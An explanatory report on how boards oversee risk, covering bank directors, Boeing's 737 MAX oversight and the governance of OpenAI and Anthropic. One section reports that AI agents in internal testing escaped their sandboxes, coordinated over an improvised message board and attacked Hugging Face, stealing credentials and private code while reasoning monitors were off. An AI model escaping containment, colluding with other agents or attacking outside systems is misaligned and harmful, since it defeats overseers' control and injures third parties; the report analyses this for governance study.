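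Expert directors may also have had no effect on risk, if banks that already planned to take risks looked for directors who could advise them. The researchers checked whether powerful chief executives had picked experts to approve existing plans, and found no evidence of it. But they compared different banks, and few banks changed their boards enough to show what happened when an expert joined.

Findings also depend on how a study defines "expert." Minton and colleagues included professional investors, accountants, finance executives of ordinary companies, and professors of economics or business. Fernandes and Fich instead counted directors' years of banking experience and, as Minton and colleagues note, got very different results. Directors who spent years approving loans may know more about how loans go wrong than those who worked in fund management. Erkens and colleagues found no clear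 link between financial expertise and crisis returns in their worldwide sample.

### Politicians on the boards of German and Spanish banks

Hau and Thum (2009) collected the biographies of 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. Board members at state-owned banks had much less experience in finance and management than those at private banks. Banks whose boards had less financial experience suffered larger losses in the crisis.

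Many state-owned German banks belonged to regional governments, which put politicians and officials on their boards. It would be easy to conclude that public appointees are bad at controlling risk, but three things changed together in this comparison:

- a public body chose many of the directors
- those directors had little experience of finance
- the state owned the bank

State ownership could have caused losses whoever sat on the board. Regional governments guaranteed these banks' debts until July 2005, and the banks borrowed cheaply before the guarantees ended. They had few local customers to lend the money to, so several bought foreign mortgage securities. A board of experienced bankers might have bought fewer, but it would have faced the same shortage of good loans.

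Spain's savings banks, the *cajas*, had no shareholders, so comparing them makes it easier to separate the effect of directors from that of ownership. Regional and local governments, depositors, employees and founding bodies chose the people who governed them, so practically all their directors were non-shareholder directors. Cuñat and Garicano (2010) found that *cajas* whose chairs had a political past, or lacked banking experience or postgraduate education, had lent more to property developers and had more bad loans when the boom ended.

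All these banks had the same legal form, so private or public ownership can't explain the differences between them, but location could. A region with a big property boom offered more opportunities for bad lending, and its politicians may have had more interest in running the local savings bank. There were also only a few dozen savings banks, and chairs with a political past often had no banking experience, so it is hard to separate the effect of political ties from that of inexperience. The study also concerns chairs, who had much more influence than ordinary board members.

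Government-appointed directors can have banking experience. Those the US Treasury appointed were mostly veteran bankers, and their banks improved, though perhaps not because of them. This suggests that the trouble in Germany and Spain had more to do with whom governments chose, and what they wanted from the banks, than with government appointment itself.

Not all German evidence favours experts, however. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 small cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better. The researchers suspect that the entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident.

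These results are easier to reconcile if expertise helps a board pursue its goals but doesn't determine them. An inexperienced board at a state-owned bank could take risks it didn't intend by buying securities it didn't understand. A board of experts at a large American bank could knowingly approve risks because shareholders stood to gain. This explanation came after the results, so it still needs to be tested, for example by comparing equally expert directors with different duties.

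### Risk officers with real authority

Directors depend on managers for information, and a bank's traders can change its risks many times between board meetings. A chief risk officer is an executive who measures those risks every day and, at some banks, can stop a deal. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) examined whether banks with more powerful risk officers fared better.

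One risk management index for large US banks covers both the chief risk officer and the board. A bank scores higher if it has a chief risk officer, if that officer is a senior executive, and if the officer's pay, a rough measure of status, is high compared with the chief executive's. The bank also scores higher if the board's risk committee meets often and includes an independent director with financial experience.

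Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, a measure of how much a share loses on its worst days, which captures rare disasters better than ordinary volatility does. Among banks followed from 1995 to 2010, a higher score also went with lower tail risk the next year.

Becht, Bolton and Röell (2011) concluded in a review that banks with stronger risk officers lost less on average, and so did banks with less independent boards. The findings on risk officers are more consistent than those on independent directors. But a cautious bank may both give its risk officer power and avoid bad loans, so the officer's power may be a result of the bank's caution rather than the cause of it. Studies of boards have the same weakness.

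Simply having a risk committee does not seem to be enough. In the worldwide sample of Erkens and colleagues, firms with a risk committee had returns about 6 points lower than firms without one, though the difference was not statistically significant. They recorded only whether the committee existed, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how often it met and who sat on it.

Aebi and colleagues (2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the risk officer reported directly to the board instead of to the chief executive. An officer who reports to the chief executive has to rely on that person to pass on warnings about their own plans. Reporting to the board gives directors information that the chief executive doesn't control, and gives the officer some protection from dismissal.

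Risk officers and outside directors therefore seem to complement each other. The officer knows the bank's positions, which the board doesn't, but only the board can overrule the chief executive. Gontarek and Belghitar (2018) provide some support for this in *Risk governance*. They found that after US regulators raised their standards, banks whose boards adopted formal practices for setting risk appetite had lower tail risk and better performance, though these banks may have been improving in other ways too.

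### When directors had to answer to taxpayers

A well-informed board may still approve a gamble if its duty is to shareholders. After the crisis, regulators began to say that bank directors should also consider depositors and others with a stake in the bank. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, included this in its 2010 guidance. Supervisors in many countries can also reject or remove a bank's directors, so a director who ignored the new expectations risked losing future board seats.

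Vallascas and colleagues found that independent directors became more cautious, on average, after 2009, as they should have if the change in expectations mattered. From then on, banks that made their boards more independent had higher capital and steadier profits, and their shares lost less on very bad days.

But this happened only at banks that governments had rescued. At other banks, board independence still had no clear link with risk, although the same international guidance applied to them. The call to consider all stakeholders apparently had little effect unless a government had rescued the bank and was monitoring it closely.

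The rescue terms may explain part of the result. Governments often made rescued banks raise capital and sell risky businesses, and many of these banks replaced directors at the same time. The terms could therefore have led to both more independent boards and lower risk. The researchers compared each bank with itself over time and used several methods to rule out reverse causation, but these can't fully separate the effect of new directors from the effect of government demands.

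Some proposals would change whom directors represent instead of asking shareholders' directors to think more broadly. In a 2014 report, the International Monetary Fund recommended that policymakers study the merits and pitfalls of putting debt holders on bank boards (it also called for risk committees and boards independent of management). Becht (2026) suggests giving creditors and supervisors powers over a bank in proportion to the risk they bear.

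The experience of Spain's savings banks suggests that it matters which creditors sit on a board. Depositors, who are creditors, helped govern these banks throughout the property boom. But most small savers had deposit insurance, so they had little reason to question the banks' loans. Bondholders without a guarantee would have had a stronger motive to object.

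## Evidence on harm to people outside the company

Studies of bank boards come fairly close to measuring harm to outsiders, because bank failures hurt depositors and taxpayers. The people put at risk by aircraft, chemicals or AI often have no financial tie to the company, and few researchers have measured how board changes affect them. Most available studies use social responsibility ratings or injuries to the company's own employees.

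### Social responsibility ratings

Chintrakarn, Jiraporn and colleagues (2020), in *How do independent directors view corporate social responsibility (CSR)?*, found that companies forced to add independent directors by the US reform of 2002 and 2003 cut their social responsibility activity relative to companies that already had enough. The researchers think managers had been overspending on it to protect their own jobs, because good relations with regulators, neighbours and customers make a company's fortunes steadier. They also found that social responsibility activity reduced firm risk, which is consistent with this explanation.

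If so, cutting it should have made these companies riskier, yet Jiraporn and Lee found that volatility fell after the same reform. The new directors may have more than offset the added risk by reducing other risks, but the two results are hard to reconcile.

*Corporate Governance Reforms Around the World* reaches the opposite conclusion about social responsibility, using data on 3,514 companies in 34 countries from 2002 to 2011. It scores environmental and social performance from 0 to 1, and the average company scored about 0.5. After a country reformed its governance rules, its companies' scores rose by 0.021 more than those of companies elsewhere. The estimate falls to 0.016 without US companies and rises to 0.087 when the researchers weight countries differently, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

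Chintrakarn and colleagues compare American companies that had to change their boards with those that did not, while the worldwide study counts every company in a reforming country as affected, even if its board was already independent. Many of the reforms also covered auditors or separated the jobs of chair and chief executive. Companies in reforming countries started with lower scores, too. Among companies with data from before and after, their average rose from 0.487 to 0.600, while the average elsewhere rose from 0.654 to 0.721. Some of their larger gain could be lower-scoring companies catching up.

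The worldwide scores are only ratings from ASSET4, a Thomson Reuters database that relies on company reports, stock exchange filings, news and the websites of non-governmental organisations. A company might raise its score by announcing a policy that changes little. The researchers found that companies in reforming countries did not become more likely to publish separate social responsibility reports or to have outsiders check them, which is some evidence against a mere increase in publicity. Still, a company may lose points without hurting anyone if it stops giving to charity, or keep a good score despite a dangerous design until an accident happens.

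Shareholders' wishes probably matter as well. *Renewable Governance* (Dyck, Lins and colleagues, 2020) studied 3,293 companies in 41 countries and found that environmental performance improved most where investors gained more power over director elections or companies appointed women to the board. Directors who answer to shareholders may therefore reduce pollution if enough shareholders want them to.

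### Worker directors and the environment

Bartosch, Nicklich and Jackson (2026), in *Employee Voice and Corporate Governance*, found that in Germany a strong employee voice in corporate governance was a key factor in reducing companies' environmental impact, although worker directors might be expected to resist environmental measures that threaten jobs. They combined interviews with existing data and used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome.

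This method can show that employee influence and lower environmental impact occur together, but it doesn't estimate how much one more worker director would reduce emissions. Employees also influence German companies through unions and works councils, so board seats may explain only part of the association. The study has no evidence on preventing rare accidents, which is quite different from a lasting effort to cut emissions.

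### Injuries at work

Injury counts are better evidence than ratings because they record actual harm. They cover employees rather than people outside the company, but employees often bear part of the cost of an injury themselves, and a company that neglects their safety may also neglect other people's.

Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) again uses the US reform. It compares injury rates from 1996 to 2008 between workplaces whose parent companies had to move to an independent board and workplaces whose parents already had one. Where parents had to change, injuries and illnesses fell by an extra 9% of the average rate, and the chance of violating federal safety standards fell by 17% of its average. Companies that changed their boards also spent more on safety and more often tied the chief executive's pay to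 it.

Guo and Wang argue that managers had been spending less on safety than was good for shareholders, and that independent directors corrected this partly to protect their own reputations. The improvement was larger at companies that faced more media coverage or a greater risk of labour lawsuits, and was concentrated at companies where long-term, employee-friendly investors held more shares. It was smaller where unions were strong, perhaps because they had already forced managers to spend enough.

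The fairly large sample covered 377 companies, 88 of which had to change their boards, and almost 35,000 annual observations of individual workplaces, according to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*. But before the reform, workplaces at those 88 companies had nearly 4.4 more injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time employees each year than workplaces at the other companies. That gap could create an apparent effect of the reform because, as with volatility, the same percentage fall is a bigger absolute drop from a higher starting point.

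If the rates were 12 and 7.6, and better machinery alone cut both by 20%, the first would fall by about 0.9 more than the second. That difference is about a tenth of the average rate, roughly the size of the effect Guo and Wang report. The increase in safety spending makes their explanation more believable, but comparing percentage changes would be a useful check.

*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a conference paper, finds that the same reform had the opposite effect. Injuries rose at companies that moved to independent boards, and those companies became less likely to tie executives' pay to safety. Outside directors may have pressed for short-term earnings. The paper also finds more injuries where executives gained more from a volatile share price. This is one of the few direct links between incentives to take financial risk and harm to people. The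 two studies disagree even about executives' pay, so studies of the reform don't reliably show whether independent directors raise or lower injuries.

Other evidence is correlational. A study of 266 US companies from 2002 to 2011, described by the Mendoza School of Business, found better workplace safety where boards had more women. SafeWork NSW's *Strengthening the priority of WHS for business leaders phase 1 report* associates a higher share of independent directors with better safety at large listed Australian companies. These correlations may arise because companies that take safety seriously choose different directors.

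Even a reliable fall in injuries would not prove that a company had become less likely to cause a disaster. NACD, an association of US company directors, notes that the oil industry's standard injury figures looked good before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010. Preventing slips and cuts, which are common and easy to count, does little to stop an oil well from blowing out.

### What Boeing's board knew about the 737 MAX

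The directors of Boeing, the American aircraft maker, also heard more about workers' safety than about the safety of its planes. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The fullest account of the board's role is a Delaware court opinion by Zurn (2021), *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The judge took the facts from a complaint by Boeing shareholders and its attached documents. At that stage she had to treat well-supported allegations as true, and no trial later tested them.

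Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011. It was an existing aircraft with larger engines, which Boeing could sell sooner than a new design. Directors asked about engine options, the schedule and penalties in customer contracts. According to three people at the meeting, none asked how the new engines would affect safety.

The position of the engines tended to make the nose rise too far, so Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that pushed it down. The software relied on a single sensor of a type known to fail. Boeing's engineers calculated that a false activation could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but their safety analysis assumed the pilot would respond within four.

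There is no sign that anyone told Boeing's board about this before the first crash. None of the board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety, and the company's internal safety review body had no way to report to directors. In summer 2018 a senior manager at the factory warned that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. Some employees' complaints reached top executives, but none reached the board, although it did receive presentations on a workplace safety programme called Go4Zero.

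After the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, waited a week before writing to the directors. He told them the aircraft was safe and later blamed the crew. The board's first call about the crash was optional. In February 2019 the directors decided to delay any investigation of their own, and two weeks later the second aircraft crashed. Muilenburg then added figures on lost workdays, recordable injuries and near misses to his monthly report as safety data.

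Having an expert on the board might not have been enough. Five days after the second crash, the director Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole meeting to quality. He recalled that the board of Medtronic, a medical device maker, had started every meeting with product safety. David Calhoun, Boeing's lead director, had also served on Medtronic's board. At least two directors therefore knew a better way to oversee a dangerous product, but in the court's account, neither proposed it until after the second crash.

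### The legal duty to oversee central risks

Boeing's shareholders sued under Delaware's *Caremark* duty, named after a 1996 case. Directors can be personally liable if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore what it reveals. Such cases are very hard to win because shareholders must show more than carelessness. They must show that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were failing to do their job.

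The Delaware Supreme Court made the duty more demanding in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three customers died. Its board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report on it. Managers had received warning signs that never reached the directors. The court held that a board must make a good-faith effort to monitor a risk that is "mission critical", and that Blue Bell's compliance with some food regulations did not prove its board had done so.

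Zurn found Boeing's case very similar and allowed the main claim against the directors to proceed. In her view, Collins's emails showed that directors knew the board should have been monitoring safety.

The duty protects outsiders only indirectly. Zurn wrote that the primary victims were the dead and their families, but the lawsuit concerned the billions of dollars Boeing and its shareholders had lost. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, according to ISS's *Investors Await Boeing 737 MAX Settlement*. The victims' families had to seek compensation separately.

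The *Caremark* duty concerns what a board monitors, not how much risk it accepts. Directors who receive honest reports and lawfully choose a risky plan have probably met the duty. It could help a safety director by making managers report regularly, but it doesn't require other directors to share that director's priorities.

### The safety committee and the missing bolts

In April 2019, soon after the second crash, Boeing's board formed a temporary committee to examine how the company designed and built aircraft. One member, the retired admiral Edmund Giambastiani, was the only director present at more than half of its 18 fact-finding sessions. On the committee's recommendation, the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee that August. The shareholder settlement, announced in 2021, added requirements about who should sit on the board.

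| | Before the crashes | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for aircraft safety | None | Aerospace Safety Committee |
| Safety at board meetings | Irregular | On the agenda of every meeting |
| Directors with aviation, engineering or product safety expertise | No minimum | At least three |
| Chair of the board | The chief executive | A separate, independent director |
| Employees' safety concerns | No route to the board | A new safety organisation, plus an ombudsperson for five years |

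Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* adds that Boeing had to appoint one new director with this expertise within a year. These were safety seats in that Boeing reserved them for people with relevant knowledge, but shareholders still elected the directors, who had the same duties as the rest of the board.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at 14,830 feet, about six minutes after the plane left Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing.

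Boeing factory workers had opened the plug in September 2023 to repair rivets, without creating the required record. They closed it the next day, when none of the specialists assigned to that job were working. Because there was no record, nobody inspected the work. The investigators blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and oversee its factory workers adequately. They also found that Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate for the previous two years. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, had failed to make Boeing fix repeated problems with how it documented the removal of parts, they found.

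Shareholders sued again, alleging that directors had ignored dozens of warnings and approved production targets that the company could not meet safely, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026, concluding that nothing the directors had been told obliged them to act and that they had not overseen managers in bad faith, according to ch-aviation's *Court drops suit against Boeing execs over B737-9 incident*. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) notes that the court record showed the new committee and reporting arrangements in regular use. The safety committee met within a day of the blowout and twice more in the following week, according to Compliance Podcast Network's *Boeing, Caremark, and the Evidence of Good-Faith Oversight*.

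The ruling and the accident investigation are compatible because the court considered whether directors had tried in good faith to oversee safety, while the investigators considered why the bolts were missing. A committee can meet regularly and read every report without learning that a factory is skipping inspections.

### Why the blowout does not settle whether the safety seats worked

The case against the safety seats is that the committee was responsible for manufacturing as well as design, so its responsibilities included this problem. Nobody recorded this particular job, but the FAA knew that poor records were a recurring problem. Directors with factory experience might have asked how often workers removed parts without documenting it.

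But nobody knows how many accidents Boeing would have had without the committee. If an expert director persuaded managers to redesign a faulty part in 2022, the accident this prevented will never appear in any data. The committee also came at about the same time as a separate chair, closer attention from regulators and a criminal settlement with the Justice Department, so even a perfect safety record afterwards would not have shown which of these had helped.

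Companies also tend to create safety seats on their boards after something has gone wrong, so a simple comparison of aircraft makers would probably find more accidents at those with safety committees, even if the committees did not cause them.

### How many firm-years it would take

With enough companies, researchers could randomly assign safety seats and compare the results. For rare disasters, though, they would need an impossible amount of data. Suppose each company has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year, and a safety seat halves it to 1 in 2,000. One company observed for one year is a firm-year. The number of firm-years needed in each group, with and without seats, is roughly

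7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly risks. The 7.85 comes from two common standards: an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. Here the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0015 ÷ 0.00000025, or about 47,000 firm-years in each group and 94,000 in total.

| Yearly risk without a safety seat | Firm-years needed to detect a halving | Time needed with 200 companies |
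|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1,900 | 9 years |
| 1 in 100 | 9,400 | 47 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94,000 | 470 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 940,000 | 4,700 years |

In each case, about 70 disasters would have to happen before researchers could expect a clear answer. There are far fewer than 200 makers of large aircraft or advanced AI systems. The calculation also assumes that disasters at different companies are independent, so the numbers would be even higher if companies shared a supplier or copied a design.

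The worldwide study of social responsibility covered 20,293 firm-years, a large sample for research on boards. If half of them had come from companies with safety seats, and those seats halved the risk of disaster, researchers could expect about five disasters in that group and ten in the other. They would fail to detect the difference about three times out of four, so a finding of "no clear effect" would be only weak evidence that safety seats don't reduce the risk.

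Single cases provide only a little evidence. If someone thinks safety seats are equally likely to halve the 1-in-1,000 annual risk of disaster or to do nothing, a disaster at a company with such a seat should lower their confidence that the seats work from 50% to 33%, because a disaster is twice as likely if the seat does nothing. Ten years without a disaster should raise their confidence only to 50.1%, because a disaster was very unlikely in that time even if the seat does nothing.

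Near misses are more common than accidents, so researchers could detect a halving of a 1-in-20 risk with about 1,900 firm-years of data. But a good safety director may persuade employees to report more of them. If a company has 100 near misses a year, employees might report 30 of them to the board. If a new safety director halves the number of near misses but employees now report 80% of them, reports rise to 40 and the company appears to have become more dangerous.

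Engineers can sometimes estimate a rare risk without waiting for accidents by working out how a system could fail and how often. Shortly after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the MCAS software would cause an average of one fatal crash every two to three years in the existing fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. Boeing also judged the risk unacceptable, but its managers did not explain the danger to the board.

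## What safety-minded directors at AI companies can do and have done

Boeing reserved board seats for people who understood aircraft, but shareholders still elected them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have gone further. A charity appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's. Both arrangements are meant to keep profit from overriding a public mission. But two companies are a small sample with few dated decisions, and much more is public about their directors' powers than about how the directors have used them.

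Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing, states the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits everyone.

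### OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and its directors had to put the mission ahead of profit. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

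Formally, these directors had about as much power as a board can have, because no shareholder could outvote or dismiss them. They lacked leverage, though, over the people who made the company valuable. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it can't make employees stay or investors keep funding the company. If the staff had left to build similar models elsewhere, the directors would have kept control of OpenAI and lost most of their influence over the technology. Even a director who cared only about the mission might then have preferred to give way.

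The episode is limited evidence about risk because it isn't a clear case of directors trying and failing to stop a dangerous product. An independent review found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, though Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened. The episode does show that control of the board wasn't enough to make a dismissal last a week. Employees and investors give up much less when one model is held back for a month than when they lose their chief executive, so directors may find smaller decisions easier to enforce.

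### The foundation's powers since 2025

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that put its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that had criticised the original plan, describes the main concessions.

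The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The foundation received 26% of the shares. If votes are proportional to shareholdings, removing a director the foundation wanted to keep would take about 90% of the other shareholders' votes (67 ÷ 74).

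On most questions, the company's directors may balance the mission against profit, but on safety and security they must consider only the mission. They should therefore give full weight to external harm, even if shareholders would bear little of it.

The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company develops and releases models. The committee can require changes or halt a release, even when a model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. If the foundation neglects these duties, the attorneys general can intervene on the public's behalf, whereas Boeing's shareholders could sue only over the company's losses.

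The overlap between the two boards weakens these powers. When the restructuring took effect, everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A director who had just approved a commercial plan for the company would have to judge it again for the foundation, under a different duty.

The foundation also profits when the company does. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, so a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would have cost the foundation about $1.3 billion. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that these incentives could bias the committee towards speed.

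OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for judging whether a model is safe enough to release. An internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or a designated substitute decides. If they approve the model, it is released unless the committee learns of a problem in time and uses its power to halt the release.

### Two formal delays

Kolter testified about the committee's record in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), he said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions or requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions. He said it had met no pushback.

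This is the best evidence so far that safety-minded directors have changed what an AI company did. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why. A two-day delay to finish a test and a two-month delay to fix a dangerous model would each count as one delay. The committee also existed before the restructuring, so the delays may not have depended on its new powers.

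Managers may not have pushed back because they accept the committee's authority, or because it has only asked for delays they didn't mind. Unanimous votes on German supervisory boards are hard to interpret for the same reason. The informal delays suggest that directors can slow a release without a vote by asking managers for evidence they don't yet have.

It is also unclear which models the committee has cleared. Kolter referred to a "final review", so the committee presumably looked at the models that OpenAI later released. But there is no public account of what it asked for or what managers changed.

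In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) from 2017 to 2021, joined the foundation's board and the committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* describes him as joining the company's board as well, but according to the OpenAI Foundation he is only a non-voting observer there. He can vote on the foundation's board, which appoints the company's directors, and on the committee, which can halt a release.

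Christiano's appointment also seems to meet a condition set by the attorneys general, who had given OpenAI a year to name a second foundation director who was not also a company director. Not For Private Gain had complained that ten months had passed without one. Christiano knows enough about the technology to question what managers tell him, which most outside directors can't do. But he has served for only a few months, and no public decision yet shows his influence.

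### The attack on Hugging Face

The hardest test of OpenAI's arrangements came in the summer of 2026. During internal testing, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of the isolated environments OpenAI had put them in. They then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
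| 12 May | Agents working on separate tasks start using an improvised message board |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff link suspicious activity to a test but advise that they needn't stop it |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then patches |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes testing the models' hacking abilities |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces new safeguards and slower training |
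| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole its credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

It isn't known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether it had any part in the decisions to continue. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation. If the warnings reached only the staff, the committee was in much the same position as Boeing's board before the first crash.

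The committee's best-known power, halting a release, would not have helped against the attack, because OpenAI had not released these models. The committee also oversees development and can require precautions short of a halt. For example, it could probably have insisted that OpenAI run the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which were not running during these tests. But it would have had to know how staff were conducting individual tests.

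Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the means to find out. Its members are part-time, and the group found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. OpenAI may have such staff but not have announced them. The group also points out that two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are important OpenAI customers.

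Its other complaint is about the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promised to review the document at least once a year but had not updated it since April 2025. OpenAI was also supposed to add safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities before any model reached that level, but it classified Astra, its next major model, as critical for hacking without having done so. In May 2026 it published a second, weaker framework to comply with Californian and European rules. The second framework makes outside testing optional and mostly covers models that customers can use, not those still inside the company.

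In OpenAI's favour, it paused some of the work on Astra as the model approached the critical level, and it promised to update the framework after the attack. Both were sacrifices that a less cautious company might have avoided. But Not For Private Gain attributes the pause to the company, not to the committee, so we can't count it with Kolter's two delays as evidence of what directors do.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

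Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain the design, which they helped draft as the company's lawyers. A special share lets the trustees elect some of the directors, at first one out of five and eventually a majority. The company picked the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting its directors and chief executive. The trustees can request any information they reasonably need, with exceptions such as confidential customer data, and they receive advance notice of certain major decisions.

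*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and has had the right to do so since February 2026. The trust's share carries no claim on profits, so it loses nothing if Anthropic's value falls. Its four directors are therefore purer examples of non-shareholder directors than OpenAI's, whose appointing body owns a large part of the company. But their duty is less strict, because they must weigh the mission against shareholders' interests even on safety, where OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission.

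Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management and strategy, so they influence risk mainly through the directors they choose. It's unclear whether those directors have the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar interviewed by Stokel-Walker, had seen no explicit rule that managers must defer to the board on this.

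Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, which has 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the share follows the ordinary shareholders' vote if most of the founders can't agree, and it disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

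### What the share listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, describes who elected the directors before the listing, and Zinner describes who elects them now:

| Directors | Before the listing | After the listing |
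|---|---|---|
| Four | The trust | The trust |
| Two | Common shareholders | General shareholder vote, of which the founders hold 50.1% |
| One | Investors with voting preferred shares | The same general vote |

Outside investors thus lost the only director they had chosen. People who bought shares in the offering belong to a group capped at 49.9% of the general vote. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, have no general vote. The listing therefore strengthened the founders against other shareholders but left the trust's majority intact.

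Investors can still make caution expensive by selling their shares or refusing to invest more. Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Most of these payments will probably come due on schedule even if a model is late, so a long delay would hurt the company no matter who elected its directors.

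Anthropic has also given employees a limited vote, through a class of shares for staff other than the founders. These shares carry no claim on profits and carry votes only on certain matters. Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, which may be one of those matters. Approving someone else's choice would still give employees much less power than codetermination.

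Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The original design similarly allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the trust's powers without its consent. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is strongest when founders and staff disagree. If both wanted to release a model that the trust's directors opposed, they would have a legal way to overrule the trust, whereas OpenAI's employees and investors relied on pressure to prevail over its board in 2023.

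### How the trust has used its powers

The trust's known decisions are all appointments. In April 2026, it put Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, on Anthropic's board. It has also chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and apparently Chris Liddell, a former White House official. It isn't publicly known whether the trust has ever removed a director or asked one to oppose a project.

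The trust has been slow to fill its fourth board seat. Jay Kreps resigned as a director in May, and loops found the seat still vacant in early October. That left six directors, three chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had wanted to stop a project and the other three to continue it, Amodei could have decided the matter. The trust's right to choose a majority of the board was of little use in a dispute with the founders until it named a fourth director.

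According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Neither comes from AI research. Mowshowitz similarly calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. But Narasimhan has relevant experience, because drug companies have to test for rare harms before they can sell a product. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. No decision by the committee seems to be public, so its existence is evidence only of what the board intended.

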